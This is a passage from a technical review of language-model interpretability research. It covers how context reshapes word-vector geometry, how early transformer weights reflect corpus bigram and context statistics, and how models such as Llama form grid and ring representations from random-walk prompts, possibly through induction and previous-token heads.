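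For the geometry of a group of words, it matters whether context moves all of them in the same way, as it mostly does with Llama's weekdays. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, separate shared from word-specific effects. They average a word's vectors within a grammatical class, such as "walk" as a verb, and write the average for word $i$ in class $c$ as

$$\mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

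The part $\beta$ shifts all verbs alike, and $\gamma$ is the remainder specific to "walk" as a verb. In six pretrained transformers, $\gamma$ was consistently present and grew across the layers. Context therefore shifts words together and also changes their relative positions, which is necessary for "May" to return to the month circle.

Some of this may come from the network itself rather than the language. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages in which word and class had purely additive effects. Networks with a nonlinearity still developed a measurable $\gamma$ in 45 percent of runs, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. Its median size was only 0.6 percent of the representation in the widest networks, but a theory based only on the statistics of the language would predict none.

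*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) splits each layer's update into a predicted part and a residual, without averaging over words. The method predicts each token's next vector from its current one, using a simple map fitted to similar vectors. The full update points in almost the same direction as the predicted one. In four Pythia models, the size of the residual correlates at 0.80 to 0.91 with how much the model's output changes when the prediction replaces the layer.

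The correlation is weak support for Yoo's view that the important computation is in the residual, because a larger error in any part of a vector would tend to change the output more. The result also doesn't mean that token type is enough to predict most of what a layer does, since the current vector already contains context gathered by earlier layers.

### From frequent tokens to months, and from measurement to theory

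The rollout does not show what happens to the shapes that the static theory predicts. It tracks only 1,000 token types, and a token must make up about one in 10,000 of the text to be included. Some month names pass this threshold in GPT-2, but many of the 48 states surely do not, and Gemma has no single tokens for years. All twelve months together would contribute only 1.2 percent of the average score. The circle of months could therefore be badly distorted while the score stayed at 0.83 if each month had its own error, though errors that all pointed the same way would cancel and leave the circle intact. The word "May" would be a problem in any case, because the kernel, like $M^\star$, has a single row for all the word's meanings.

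More fundamentally, the kernel is measured on the finished model. The rollout shows that token-type averages at one layer largely determine those at the next, but a theory of average attention would have to derive the rates $W$ and the weights from text to match the static theory. This looks more feasible early in training. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) approximates a model's parameters with corpus statistics, and replacing Pythia's attention with averages at that stage barely changes its loss.

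## Transformer weights early in training as corpus statistics

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* derives a transformer's weights from word counts, without measuring a trained model. The derivation works because training starts from weights close to zero. The network's predictions are therefore nearly uniform for the first few steps, so each update depends almost entirely on the text.

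### Three tables from four sentences

The theory uses three tables of counts. An example corpus with a seven-word vocabulary has four sentences: "winter brings snow", "winter brings ice", "summer brings sun" and "summer brings heat". The network predicts each sentence's second word from the first and its third word from the first two.

The bigram matrix $B$ records which word comes directly after which:

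$$B_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{|V|}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the share of word $i$ among the input words, $P(j \mid i)$ is how often $j$ follows it, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. "Brings" makes up half of the input words, and "snow" follows it a quarter of the time, so the entry for this pair is 0.125 − 0.071 = 0.054. The subtracted 0.071 is what uniform guessing would give.

The interchangeability matrix $B^\top B$ compares the columns of $B$, so its entry for two words is large when they tend to follow the same words. "Snow", "ice", "sun" and "heat" follow "brings" equally often, so by this measure "snow" is as similar to "sun" as it is to "ice".

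The context matrix $\Phi$ records how often word $j$ appears anywhere before word $i$. With $T$ input positions, and before a similar centring step, its entries are

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{t}\sum_{m=1}^{t} P(\text{word } t+1 \text{ is } i,\ \text{word } m \text{ is } j)$$

The entry for "snow" is 0.0625 with "winter" and zero with "summer", so $\Phi$, unlike $B^\top B$, separates the winter words from the summer words. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, $B$ links "red" to "truck", $B^\top B$ links "happy" to "sad", and $\Phi$ links "fish" to "pond".

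Of the three tables, $\Phi$ is closest to the static theory's $M^\star$, but it treats frequent words differently. When a pair of words co-occurs at the chance rate, $M^\star$ is zero, but $B_{ij}$ is $P(i)\,(P(j) - 1/|V|)$. This is positive whenever $j$ is more common than the average word, and $\Phi$ has the same bias. These tables would therefore produce a clean circle of months only if the months were about equally frequent.

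### How the weights grow

The theorem covers a transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs or layer norm. The transformer's residual stream has one coordinate for each word in the vocabulary, so each word starts on its own axis and the model doesn't learn an embedding.

If all weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes only the output matrix $W_O$, which turns the final vector into scores for the next word. The update pairs each input word with the difference between the actual next word and a uniform guess, and its average over the corpus is $B$. The value matrices, which determine what an attention head outputs, don't change because their gradient passes back through $W_O$, which is still zero.

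In the second step, $W_O$ is no longer zero. Attention is still spread evenly over the preceding words, so the update to the value matrices pairs the average of those words with the next word, which gives $\Phi^\top$. The update then passes this result back through $B^\top$. The query–key matrices, which determine where a head attends, start to change only in the third step, once the value matrices are non-zero. Their update, $Q$, is a longer composition built from $B^\top B\,\Phi$ and the training texts. It raises attention to earlier words that tend to precede whatever usually comes next.

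After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the weights are close to these leading terms:

| Weights | Leading term | Permitted error | Multiplier at $s=5$, $\eta=0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | $s\eta\,B$ | $3s^2\eta^2$ | 0.025 |
| Value matrix, every layer | $\binom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\Phi^\top B^\top$ | $12s^3\eta^3$ | 0.00025 |
| Query–key matrix, every layer | $\big(3\binom{s}{4}+2\binom{s}{3}\big)\eta^4\,Q$ | $13s^5\eta^5T$ | 0.00000002 |

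All layers get the same leading terms because the residual stream carries almost the same signal back to each of them. The layers can differ only through the smaller corrections.

The proof requires zero or very small random starting weights, updates computed on the whole corpus, at most $\sqrt{T}/4$ layers, and

$$s\eta \le \min\left(\frac{5}{8\sqrt{T}},\ \frac{1}{12L}\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. For three layers, texts of 200 words and a learning rate of 0.005, this allows five steps. Even then, the permitted error for the query–key matrix is many times larger than its leading term, so in this setting the theorem guarantees little about where the heads attend. With zero initialisation, a much smaller learning rate would make the bound informative.

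The leading terms also limit what the model can predict. For a given context, the score for a next word depends only on that word's column of $W_O$. In the four-sentence corpus, "snow" and "sun" have identical columns in $B$, so a model made of the leading terms gives them equal scores after "winter brings", even though $\Phi$ contains the information needed to choose between them. Only the corrections can give the two words different scores. The theorem bounds the size of these corrections but does not specify their form.

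For the months, the theorem is consistent with the wave argument. If all seasonal words were equally frequent and their counts depended only on the gap between their dates, $B$ and $\Phi$ would both preserve the Fourier modes, and so would their products. As with average attention, the products would favour the slow annual wave if both associations fade with distance. However, the published tests cover the weights as a whole, not months specifically.

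### A toy model and Pythia-1.4B

In practice, the agreement holds well beyond the range the proof covers. The team trained a three-layer model of the kind the theorem describes on TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. During 100 passes through the training texts, or about 3,200 updates, the cosine similarity between the learned weights and their leading terms never fell below 0.998. With a learning rate ten times as high, it was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the matrices, so these figures do not measure how fast the weights grow.

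In another test, the leading term was removed from one trained matrix at a time. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss to 8.29, worse than uniform guessing. Removing it from a value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53, while removing it from a query–key matrix raised the loss by at most 0.012. The theorem's description of attention is thus accurate in direction, but the weights it describes hardly affect the output at this stage.

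Pythia-1.4B, an open model with checkpoints released from throughout training, is a harder test. It has MLPs and many heads, and its residual stream is far narrower than its vocabulary, so the team could not compare its weights directly with the tables. Instead, they fed in each token on its own, recorded the vectors at every layer, and compared the similarities between tokens with those from the theory. The corpus counts came from 100,000 OpenWebText documents.

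Early in training, the match for the vectors was strong in all layers, and the match for attention was strong in all but the first. Both then weakened, starting in the earlier layers. Leaving out the MLP's output made little difference except in the first layer, where the MLP seemed to play the role that the theory assigns to the value matrix. Single-token inputs, like the isolated month names in Gemma, show how a model arranges its vocabulary but not how it processes a sentence.

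### When averages can replace attention

Adler and colleagues tested the early stage on ordinary text, using 19 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. They replaced the output of every attention head with its mean-field prediction for the text wherever the current token was one of the 1,000 most frequent types, about 65 percent of positions. The mean-field prediction ignores word order. They left the rest of the model unchanged.

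Up to about step 100, the replacement changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), while the loss itself fell by more than three nats, which corresponds to a 20-fold rise in the typical probability of the correct token. The effect began to grow at around step 128, after some 270 million tokens, and kept growing through steps 1,000 to 2,000. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, form during those later steps. The timing was the same at all three sizes, and extending the replacement to 4,000 token types, or 80 percent of positions, did not change the result.

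Attention is easy to replace at this stage because it has barely changed from its random initialization. Until step 128, the average attention between token types stays almost constant, and a head's attention per available token varies by a factor of only about 1.5 between types. The model learns through its embeddings, values and MLPs instead. This agrees with the theorem, in which the query–key weights grow last and most slowly.

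The result is weaker evidence that the model is learning from word pairs, because a model that ignored context and predicted every token from its overall frequency would also pass the replacement test. Pythia is close to doing so at this point. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, compared Pythia's predictions with plain word frequencies and found the closest match at step 256 for the 410-million-parameter model and step 128 for the one-billion-parameter model. Much of the three-nat improvement may therefore come from learning which tokens are common. The replacement also uses averages measured on each checkpoint, so it does not test whether those averages could be computed from corpus counts alone.

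Word categories mostly appear after this period. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise 35 WordNet categories, such as animals, from the rows of Pythia-160M's unembedding. For 33 of them, accuracy rose most between steps 128 and 1,000. The unembedding as a whole reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600. At least in this matrix, much of the semantic geometry forms while attention is becoming specific to the context. Pair counts could still be the source of that geometry, but by then attention no longer closely matches its average.

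### Pairs before larger groups

The idea that networks learn simple statistics first is older than these results. Nora Belrose and colleagues had found that Pythia learns the frequencies of single tokens and then those of adjacent pairs. Rende, Gerace and colleagues extended this work to larger groups of tokens in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024). They defined the order of an interaction as the number of tokens that jointly affect a probability in a way that no combination of smaller groups can reproduce.

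The paper's clearest test used artificial sequences in which tokens interact four at a time. The network had three layers of simplified attention whose weights do not depend on the input, with a squaring step between layers. Its loss first levelled off at the best value that any pairwise model can reach, then at the best value for groups of three, and finally approached the optimum. The layers changed in order from last to first, whereas in the theorem all layers change alike. The difference arises because this network's first layer affects the output only through the squaring step, so it gets almost no signal while its weights are small.

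To study natural text, Rende and colleagues made simplified copies of TinyStories, using generators that could represent interactions among only a limited number of words. They then trained a four-layer transformer to fill in missing words in the real stories and tested it on the copies. Its loss stopped improving after about 10,000 training steps on the copy limited to groups of three words, and after about 30,000 on the copy limited to groups of nine. It was still falling at 100,000 steps on the copy that allowed groups of up to 33. The losses of a two-layer model trained to predict the next token followed the same sequence.

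These experiments support a progression from simple to complex, but only the artificial data provide evidence of a distinct pairwise stage, because the simplest copy of the natural text already includes groups of three. Frequency might also explain the order. *Position* (2026), an essay on the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks learn common patterns first and that common patterns tend to be simple. In that case, a model could learn a stock phrase of five words before it learned the association between two uncommon words, such as the names of two small states.

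### Whether late geometry depends on the early stage

In arguing that their theory applies to trained transformers, Karkada and colleagues assume that later learning builds on this early stage. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* likewise suggests that early associations, such as the one between "fish" and "pond", will anchor later learning.

Some early structure lasts. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that a single direction encoding overall token frequencies forms within a few thousand training steps in Pythia and is also present in fully trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Wang and colleagues found that token frequencies remain easy to read from Pythia's internal vectors long after its predictions have moved away from them. But frequency is a property of single words, and neither result shows that the arrangement of word vectors relative to each other survives.

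Finding the early structure in the weights later in training would not prove that it was carried over either, because the model keeps learning from the same text. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the gradient of the loss is concentrated on the directions that encode a given property, such as a word's frequency or part of speech. In about 45 percent of the curves for individual layers, this concentration peaked more than once, sometimes long after the property had become easy to decode. They suggest that some properties may need continual reinforcement, though they warn that their measure does not show what the model uses.

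Other evidence suggests that training substantially reworks the early geometry. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared the features that matter most for a model's behaviour after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Many features were common to all three checkpoints, but the important ones were shared mainly between the later two, and those found only at the first and last were mostly hard to interpret. At Pythia's rate of about two million tokens per step, even the first checkpoint falls well after step 128. According to earlier work summarised in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), the number of directions the representations effectively use drops sharply, recovers and later falls again. If the model only added detail to an early pairwise geometry, this number should mostly grow.

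The static theory may extend to deep layers without inheritance. An idealised language could be symmetric in the sense that moving every seasonal word forward by one month leaves the probability of every text unchanged. If the attention-only model starts from zero and is trained on this language, each gradient step treats all the months alike, so the similarity between two months depends only on the gap between them, at every layer and every stage of training. The months' Fourier modes would then appear whatever order the model learned things in. But this argument requires the symmetry to hold for whole texts, which is a much stronger condition than symmetric pair counts, and it doesn't determine which mode is largest.

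Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that changes the pair counts during only part of training. One model could train for the first few hundred steps on text with the month names scrambled by a fixed rule, and then on ordinary text. Another could start with ordinary text and switch to scrambled text for the rest of training. If the deep layers build on the early geometry, they should retain traces of the early month order in both models. If the circle in each model follows only the later text, the early stage is not needed to explain it. Training a separate model on text that preserves the pair counts but removes interactions among three or more words would show whether pair counts are enough to produce the circle.

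He and colleagues ran a related experiment on four models with 31 million parameters. Three of them differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding, which varied by a factor of 16. This moved the typical peak of the unembedding's features from step 128 to step 32, yet the final losses of all four models were within 0.06 nats of each other. Large changes in early timing can therefore have little effect on the final loss, though models with equal losses could still have different geometries. They also found that hidden vectors can contain information before the outputs reflect it. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a probe could distinguish singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's verb predictions were at chance. A test with scrambled months would therefore have to examine the internal vectors as well as the predictions.

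Such a test is feasible for small models. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) retrained Pythia models from scratch with the training text in different orders. This took about 530 hours on Nvidia A100 chips for the 70-million-parameter models and 2,730 hours for the 410-million-parameter models. A model at the lower end of this range would be enough, provided that it forms a clear month circle in its deep layers when trained normally.

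## Graphs learned from a single prompt

If the words in a prompt follow an arbitrary pattern, a trace of that pattern in the model's vectors cannot come from the training text. The weights stay fixed while the model processes the prompt, so the attention and MLP blocks must have computed the trace from the prompt. Such prompts test whether word statistics still shape the geometry when they occur only in a single prompt.

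### A grid of unrelated words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They took a random walk on the grid, moving at each step to a horizontal or vertical neighbour, and gave Llama 3.1 8B the resulting list of up to 1,400 words. The model's accuracy is the total probability it gives to neighbours of the current word. Spreading the probability evenly over the 16 words would give an accuracy of about 0.20.

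The team averaged each word's vectors at layer 26 over the latest 50 positions, which gives a type centroid for one prompt instead of a corpus. As the walk grew longer, the first two principal components of these averages came to resemble the grid. Rings and hexagonal lattices gave similar results, as did other Llama and Gemma 2 models. In one ring experiment, the vectors for "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides of the ring at layer 26, as in the prompt's graph.

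A new order given in the prompt does not always dominate the model's representations. When Park and colleagues put the seven weekdays on a ring in a scrambled order, the first two components at layer 21 still showed the ordinary week. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth components, although the model's predictions followed the new order. This test works best with an irregular order. If the new ring jumped three days at a time, it would coincide with the second harmonic of the ordinary weekday circle, which is present before the model reads the prompt.

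The team measured how well the vectors fit the graph using the Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words. On a ring of 12 words, a wave with $k$ cycles has an energy proportional to $1-\cos(2\pi k/12)$, so slow waves have low energy. The value is 0.13 for one cycle, 0.5 for two and 2 for a pattern that alternates from word to word. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. Park and colleagues suggested that the model implicitly minimises this energy, and that the reorganised vectors allow it to predict the next word.

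### Copying with two kinds of attention head

A much simpler mechanism can also solve the task, using the induction heads described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). An induction head relies on a previous-token head, which copies information from each position to the next. If the walk contains "apple bird", the previous-token head adds information about "apple" to the residual stream at "bird". When "apple" comes up again, the induction head attends to the position that carries this information and raises the score of "bird". In a random walk, every word that follows "apple" is a neighbour of "apple", so the copied answer is always valid.

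*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) tested this explanation on the 4-by-4 grid. Llama's accuracy reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words. Arditi ranked the model's 1,024 attention heads by how strongly they showed each behaviour on repeated random text, then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid shape at layer 26 |
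|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | clear |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | survives |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | lost |
| 32 random other heads | 0.85 | – |

Without the induction heads, accuracy kept rising as the walk grew longer, but without the previous-token heads it levelled off early. Removing 32 induction heads cut accuracy by more than half even though the grid survived, so the grid alone is not enough to solve the task. It is harder to tell whether the grid helps, because removing the previous-token heads both destroys it and deprives the induction heads of their input. The drop in accuracy could come entirely from the model failing to copy.

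In the conference abstract, Arditi calls task performance "fully explained" by induction circuits, but the ablations don't fully support this claim. The accuracies of 0.30 and 0.40 are still above the 0.20 expected from guessing, so either other heads contribute or the ranking missed some of the relevant ones.

Park and colleagues rejected copying as an explanation because accuracy rose much more slowly than it would if the model could output a valid neighbour of any word that had appeared once or twice. But this rules out only perfect copying. An induction head could need many more examples if it spreads its attention over many positions, or if its output competes with what the model learned in training.

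### How one averaging step draws a circle

Previous-token heads might also produce the shape. The word before "apple" in a random walk is always one of its neighbours, and over a long walk each neighbour appears there about equally often. If a head adds the previous word's vector to the current one, the average vector for "apple" becomes its own vector plus the mean of its neighbours' vectors. Arditi applied this step once to 16 random 4,096-dimensional vectors, and the first two principal components of the resulting vectors showed a clear grid.

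A ring of 12 words makes it possible to work out the result by hand. The following calculation is an illustration of the mechanism, not a measurement on Llama. Give each word $i$ a random vector $e_i$ of length one. In thousands of dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular to each other, so their Gram matrix is close to the identity and contains no trace of the ring. One mixing step gives

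$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(e_{i-1} + e_{i+1})$$

The inner product of a mixed vector is now 1.5 with itself, 1 with a neighbour, 0.25 with a word two steps away and zero with all others. These values depend only on the distance around the ring, so by the wave argument for the months, the eigenvectors are Fourier modes. Averaging the two neighbours multiplies a wave with $k$ cycles by $\cos(2\pi k/12)$, and adding the word's own vector adds 1. The Gram matrix contains this factor twice, so its eigenvalues are

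$$\lambda_k = \big(1+\cos(2\pi k/12)\big)^2$$

or 3.48, 2.25, 1 and 0.25 for $k = 1$ to 4. After subtracting the average vector, the circle has 50 percent of the variance and the first ripple 32 percent. One averaging step therefore yields the circle that the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts for a ring, with a table of which words were adjacent in the prompt in place of corpus counts.

The mixing step also lowers the energy without any optimisation. Before mixing, the squared distance between any two words is 2. Afterwards, it is 1 for neighbours and 3 for words at least three steps apart.

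The result depends on the head copying the vector more or less unchanged. Arditi points out that a single head cannot do this exactly, because it passes the vector through a linear map that keeps only a small number of dimensions. Suppose instead that the head writes the neighbour's vector into directions unrelated to the original ones. Two adjacent words would then have nothing in common, while words two steps apart would share a neighbour. The eigenvalues would be $1+\cos^2(2\pi k/12)$:

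| Cycles around the ring | Vector copied unchanged | Vector copied into unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the circle) | 3.48 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.75 |
| 6 (alternating) | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The leading component would then separate every word from both of its neighbours, and a plot would not show a circle. Llama's vectors look more like those in the middle column. When Arditi plotted single positions instead of averages, "math" after "plane" or "egg" tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the preceding word.

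The calculation also assumes that the prompt is a walk on the graph, so that each word follows one of its neighbours. For their rings, Park and colleagues instead listed random pairs of neighbours, so only every second word comes directly after a neighbour. This halves the strength of the mixing, and on a ring of 12 the circle's share of the variance falls from 50 to about 37 percent. The circle is still the largest component, so the mechanism could still explain the rings, though the explanation is weaker.

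### Why the grid appears late

The grid takes hundreds of words to appear, and Arditi lists the reason as an open problem. A single mixing step cannot explain the delay, because previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. The longer walk also doesn't simply make the averages less noisy, since Park and colleagues averaged over the latest 50 positions whether the model had read 400 words or 1,400.

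Attention heads that attend to tokens further back could help. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) presents a theory in which attention works like a graph convolution, which replaces each node's vector with an average over its neighbours. The theory assumes that each layer combines attention to earlier copies of the current word, to earlier occurrences of its neighbours, to all words equally, and to the first token of the prompt. In the real models tested, these patterns covered more than 70 percent of attention connections.

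The theory describes two kinds of convergence. Within a layer, the vectors for different occurrences of a word approach a single vector as the prompt grows, because each occurrence averages over more of the text. The permitted error at position $n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it almost halves between positions 400 and 1,400. Across layers, repeated averaging then suppresses the fast waves. On the ring of 12, if a layer gives weight $a$ to copies of the current word and $b$ to its neighbours, it multiplies a wave with $k$ cycles by

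$$a + b\cos(2\pi k/12)$$

Attention spread evenly over all words, or directed at the first token, adds the same vector everywhere, so subtracting the average removes it. With $a=b$, the circle has 1.5 times the variance of the first ripple after one layer and 5.7 times after four. Attention averaged over a corpus smooths the month circle in the same way.

This at least partly explains the delay, since the averages need enough text to settle before later layers can build on them. But the error bound shrinks gradually and does not predict an abrupt change. The theory takes the attention patterns as given, and its main version leaves out residual connections. Its limit requires an infinitely long prompt and then infinitely many layers, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers.

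Several details of the experiments fit the theory well. In Llama's plots, the outer words of the grid sit closer together than the inner ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the inner words appearing more often in a random walk, which gives them more weight in every average. Their theory also explains why the total energy falls without reaching zero. Minimising energy alone would give every word the same vector, but in Llama the fast patterns fade across the layers while the energy of the slowest ones increases.

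The team also replaced 1 percent of the steps in a walk with jumps to random words. Once the context was long enough, the model's predictions no longer contained such jumps. This agrees with the theory, but a model that only counted word pairs and chose a frequent one would also ignore the rare jumps.

One could also apply the static theory to the prompt by treating it as a tiny corpus and factorising its co-occurrence matrix. In a walk on the ring of 12, neighbours appear next to each other six times as often as chance predicts, so their entry in $M^\star$ is 1.43, and every other entry is −2. The eigenvalue for a wave with $k$ cycles is $6.86\cos(2\pi k/12)$, which gives 5.94 for the circle ($k=1$), 3.43 for the first ripple ($k=2$) and zero or less for the rest. An embedding with one vector per word would contain only the circle and the first ripple, and the circle would have 1.7 times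 the variance of the ripple.

Neighbour mixing gives almost the same ratio, 1.5, so a plot of the top components could hardly distinguish it from factorisation. The wave with three cycles might distinguish them, because it accounts for 14 percent of the variance after one mixing step and none after factorisation. But repeated mixing would shrink this wave too, so the test would have to follow the waves from layer to layer. No direct evidence yet shows that a transformer factorises anything like this matrix while processing a prompt.

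### Copied pairs or a representation of the graph

Further experiments have tried to separate copying from knowledge of the whole graph. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome replicated the original finding and tried to reconcile it with Arditi's. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that Llama relies on both copying and knowledge of the whole graph. They interleaved 100-word stretches of walks on a grid and on a ring of 16 words and varied the share of each.

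Llama needed more text to learn the grid than the ring, and the more ring text the prompt contained, the later it learned the grid. Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret this as the model comparing two hypotheses about the source of the text, with a bias toward the simpler one. Copying could produce a similar pattern, because a word on the ring has only two possible successors and a word on the grid has up to four, so evidence for each successor builds up more slowly on the grid. Adding ring text also leaves less grid text in a prompt of the same length.

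When the grid and the ring used the same 16 words in equal shares, the two graphs appeared in different principal components of the word averages. The team argues that copying would have produced a single blend, but a blend can have separate components. Neighbour mixing would give each word half the average of its grid neighbours plus half the average of its ring neighbours. If the slow patterns of the two graphs are roughly uncorrelated across the words, each is close to an eigenvector of the combined matrix, much as season and grammatical attributes have separate eigenvectors in the static theory. Principal components are always perpendicular, so finding them perpendicular here is not further evidence.

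The paper's measure of fit supports its conclusion even less. Kowalyshyn and colleagues report that the normalised energy for the ring rose from 0.785 at short context to 0.828 at 1,400 words. Lower energy means a better match to the graph, so the match got slightly worse with the longer context.

Their interventions are better evidence that something about the graph affects the output. They copied the residual stream at the last word of a grid prompt into a ring prompt ending in the same word. This restored 60 percent of the preference for grid neighbours over ring neighbours at layer 16, and 99 percent at layer 30. The layer 30 result is unsurprising, because by then the vector contains nearly the finished prediction.

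The inserted vector also raised the scores of grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the word in the ring prompt. But those neighbours could have appeared next to it in the grid prompt that supplied the vector, and induction heads could already have copied them there.

Adding the average difference between grid and ring vectors partly avoids this problem, because the same vector goes into every prompt. At its greatest strength it recovered 45 percent of the preference, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. It worked less well for particular neighbours that the prompt had not shown. Llama therefore seems to represent which graph a prompt comes from, besides whatever it copies, but this signal need not contain a map of the graph.

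A hidden grid makes exact copying harder. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) used a grid of 16 hidden positions, each of which emits one of four related words, such as four animals. They gave Gemma 2 27B only the emitted words, up to 2,048 tokens, and kept certain word pairs from neighbouring positions out of the prompt. After a long prompt, Gemma still favoured the correct words for these pairs, though less strongly than for pairs that had appeared there.

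Copying exact pairs cannot explain this result, but a looser form of copying might, because the four words at each position had similar vectors before the prompt began. If "horse" followed "bread" earlier, an induction head that responds to similar words could predict "horse" after "rice". A test with unrelated words at each position would rule this out, since the model would have to learn from the prompt which words belong together.

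Hosseini and colleagues also found that the path from one word's vector to the next became straighter in layers 15 to 25 as context grew. Neighbour mixing alone can straighten a path. If four different words in a row have perpendicular vectors, the angle between successive steps is 120 degrees without mixing. It falls to 90 degrees if each vector also includes the previous word's vector in full. But as with the grid, one mixing step does not explain why the effect increases with context, and the team did not intervene on the geometry.

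### Geometry that the model hardly uses

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B on grids and lines of 16 to 25 words. They found that the grid mostly does not help the models answer other questions about the same words, which suggests that they mostly cannot use it as a map.

One test placed the walk either at the start of the model's own reply, where the next word continued it directly, or in a user's message, where several formatting tokens came before the answer. The models usually named a valid neighbour in the first case but struggled in the second, although their vectors reflected the graph about equally well in both. A natural explanation is that the models rely on induction heads, which look up the current token. After the user's message, that token is a formatting marker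 instead of the last word of the walk.

In another test, the prompt contained the walk, then examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it, and then a new case to complete. On the 4-by-4 grid, the models got about 40 percent right. For a rule that moves only one step, choosing any neighbour seen in the walk would score 33 percent. This shortcut does not work for the two-step rule, so the models had some usable information about the layout. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75 percent on the same grid, which suggests that most of the difficulty lay in using the layout rather than learning the rule.

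The grid was also less clear in the word vectors from the examples than in those from the walk. Neighbour mixing predicts this, because a word in an example no longer follows one of its neighbours. Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations largely "inert", meaning they are present but have little effect on the answer.

The models could have represented the graph another way, such as in written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models from 2025, which write out their reasoning before answering, did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash scored close to 100 percent when the prompt gave the coordinates.

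An experiment by Park and colleagues suggests the opposite. They replaced the first two principal components of the current word's vector with those of another word on the graph. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word in 61 percent of cases on the ring and 57 percent on the grid, compared with 20 and 17 percent without the change. Replacing three components raised the figures to 77 and 68 percent.

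These directions affect the prediction, but copying could also explain this. After neighbour mixing, the components are weighted sums of the words' own vectors, so moving along them also makes the current word look more like the other word. An induction head would then retrieve the other word's successors. A test of the map itself would have to change a word's position on the grid without changing the evidence about which word it is.

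### Graphs memorised in the weights

A graph can affect a model's abilities much more when the model learns it during training. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to memorise the edges of a fixed graph. Each input was a single node and the target was one of its neighbours, so no prompt contained the graph.

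A network can store such edges as a lookup table. Each node $u$ has an arbitrary vector $\Phi(u)$, nearly perpendicular to the others, and a separate matrix $W$ records which nodes are neighbours. The score for node $v$ after node $u$ is $\Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v)$, and the vectors contain no information about the graph. Alternatively, the network can arrange the vectors so that their inner products $\Phi(u)^\top\Phi(v)$ give the scores, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues call geometric memory. If the vectors keep mainly the patterns that vary slowly across the graph, they also relate nodes that never occurred together. On a ring of 12 nodes, keeping only the slowest non-constant patterns places the nodes evenly around a circle. Nodes one, two and three steps apart then have similarities of 0.87, 0.5 and 0, although only neighbours occurred together in training.

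The main test used a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length start from one central node. Given the end of a path, the model had to name the path's first node after the centre. A model that stored the edges as a lookup table would have to trace up to ten edges backwards in a single step, which is very hard to learn without feedback on the intermediate nodes. Transformers trained on all the edges and 75 percent of the paths still solved the task for unseen paths with up to 100 percent accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. The two ends of each path had similar vectors, even in models trained only on single edges. Models whose vectors were frozen at their random starting values failed to find paths, so the learned geometry matters for this task.

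Earlier work had put small path-star graphs in the prompt instead, and transformers trained on next-token prediction failed to find the paths. The difference may arise because training can adjust the vectors over thousands of updates, whereas a model processing a prompt has only a fixed number of layers to average neighbours. The experiments do not isolate this cause because the training objectives and data also differed.

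The geometry resembles that of the static theory, but the transformers, unlike word2vec, had enough capacity for a lookup table and so did not have to compress anything. On small graphs, they could fit the edges with frozen vectors. Gradient descent found the lookup table in about two steps, compared with about 100 for the geometry. The geometry still appeared, even without weight decay or dropout, which are commonly used to discourage memorisation.

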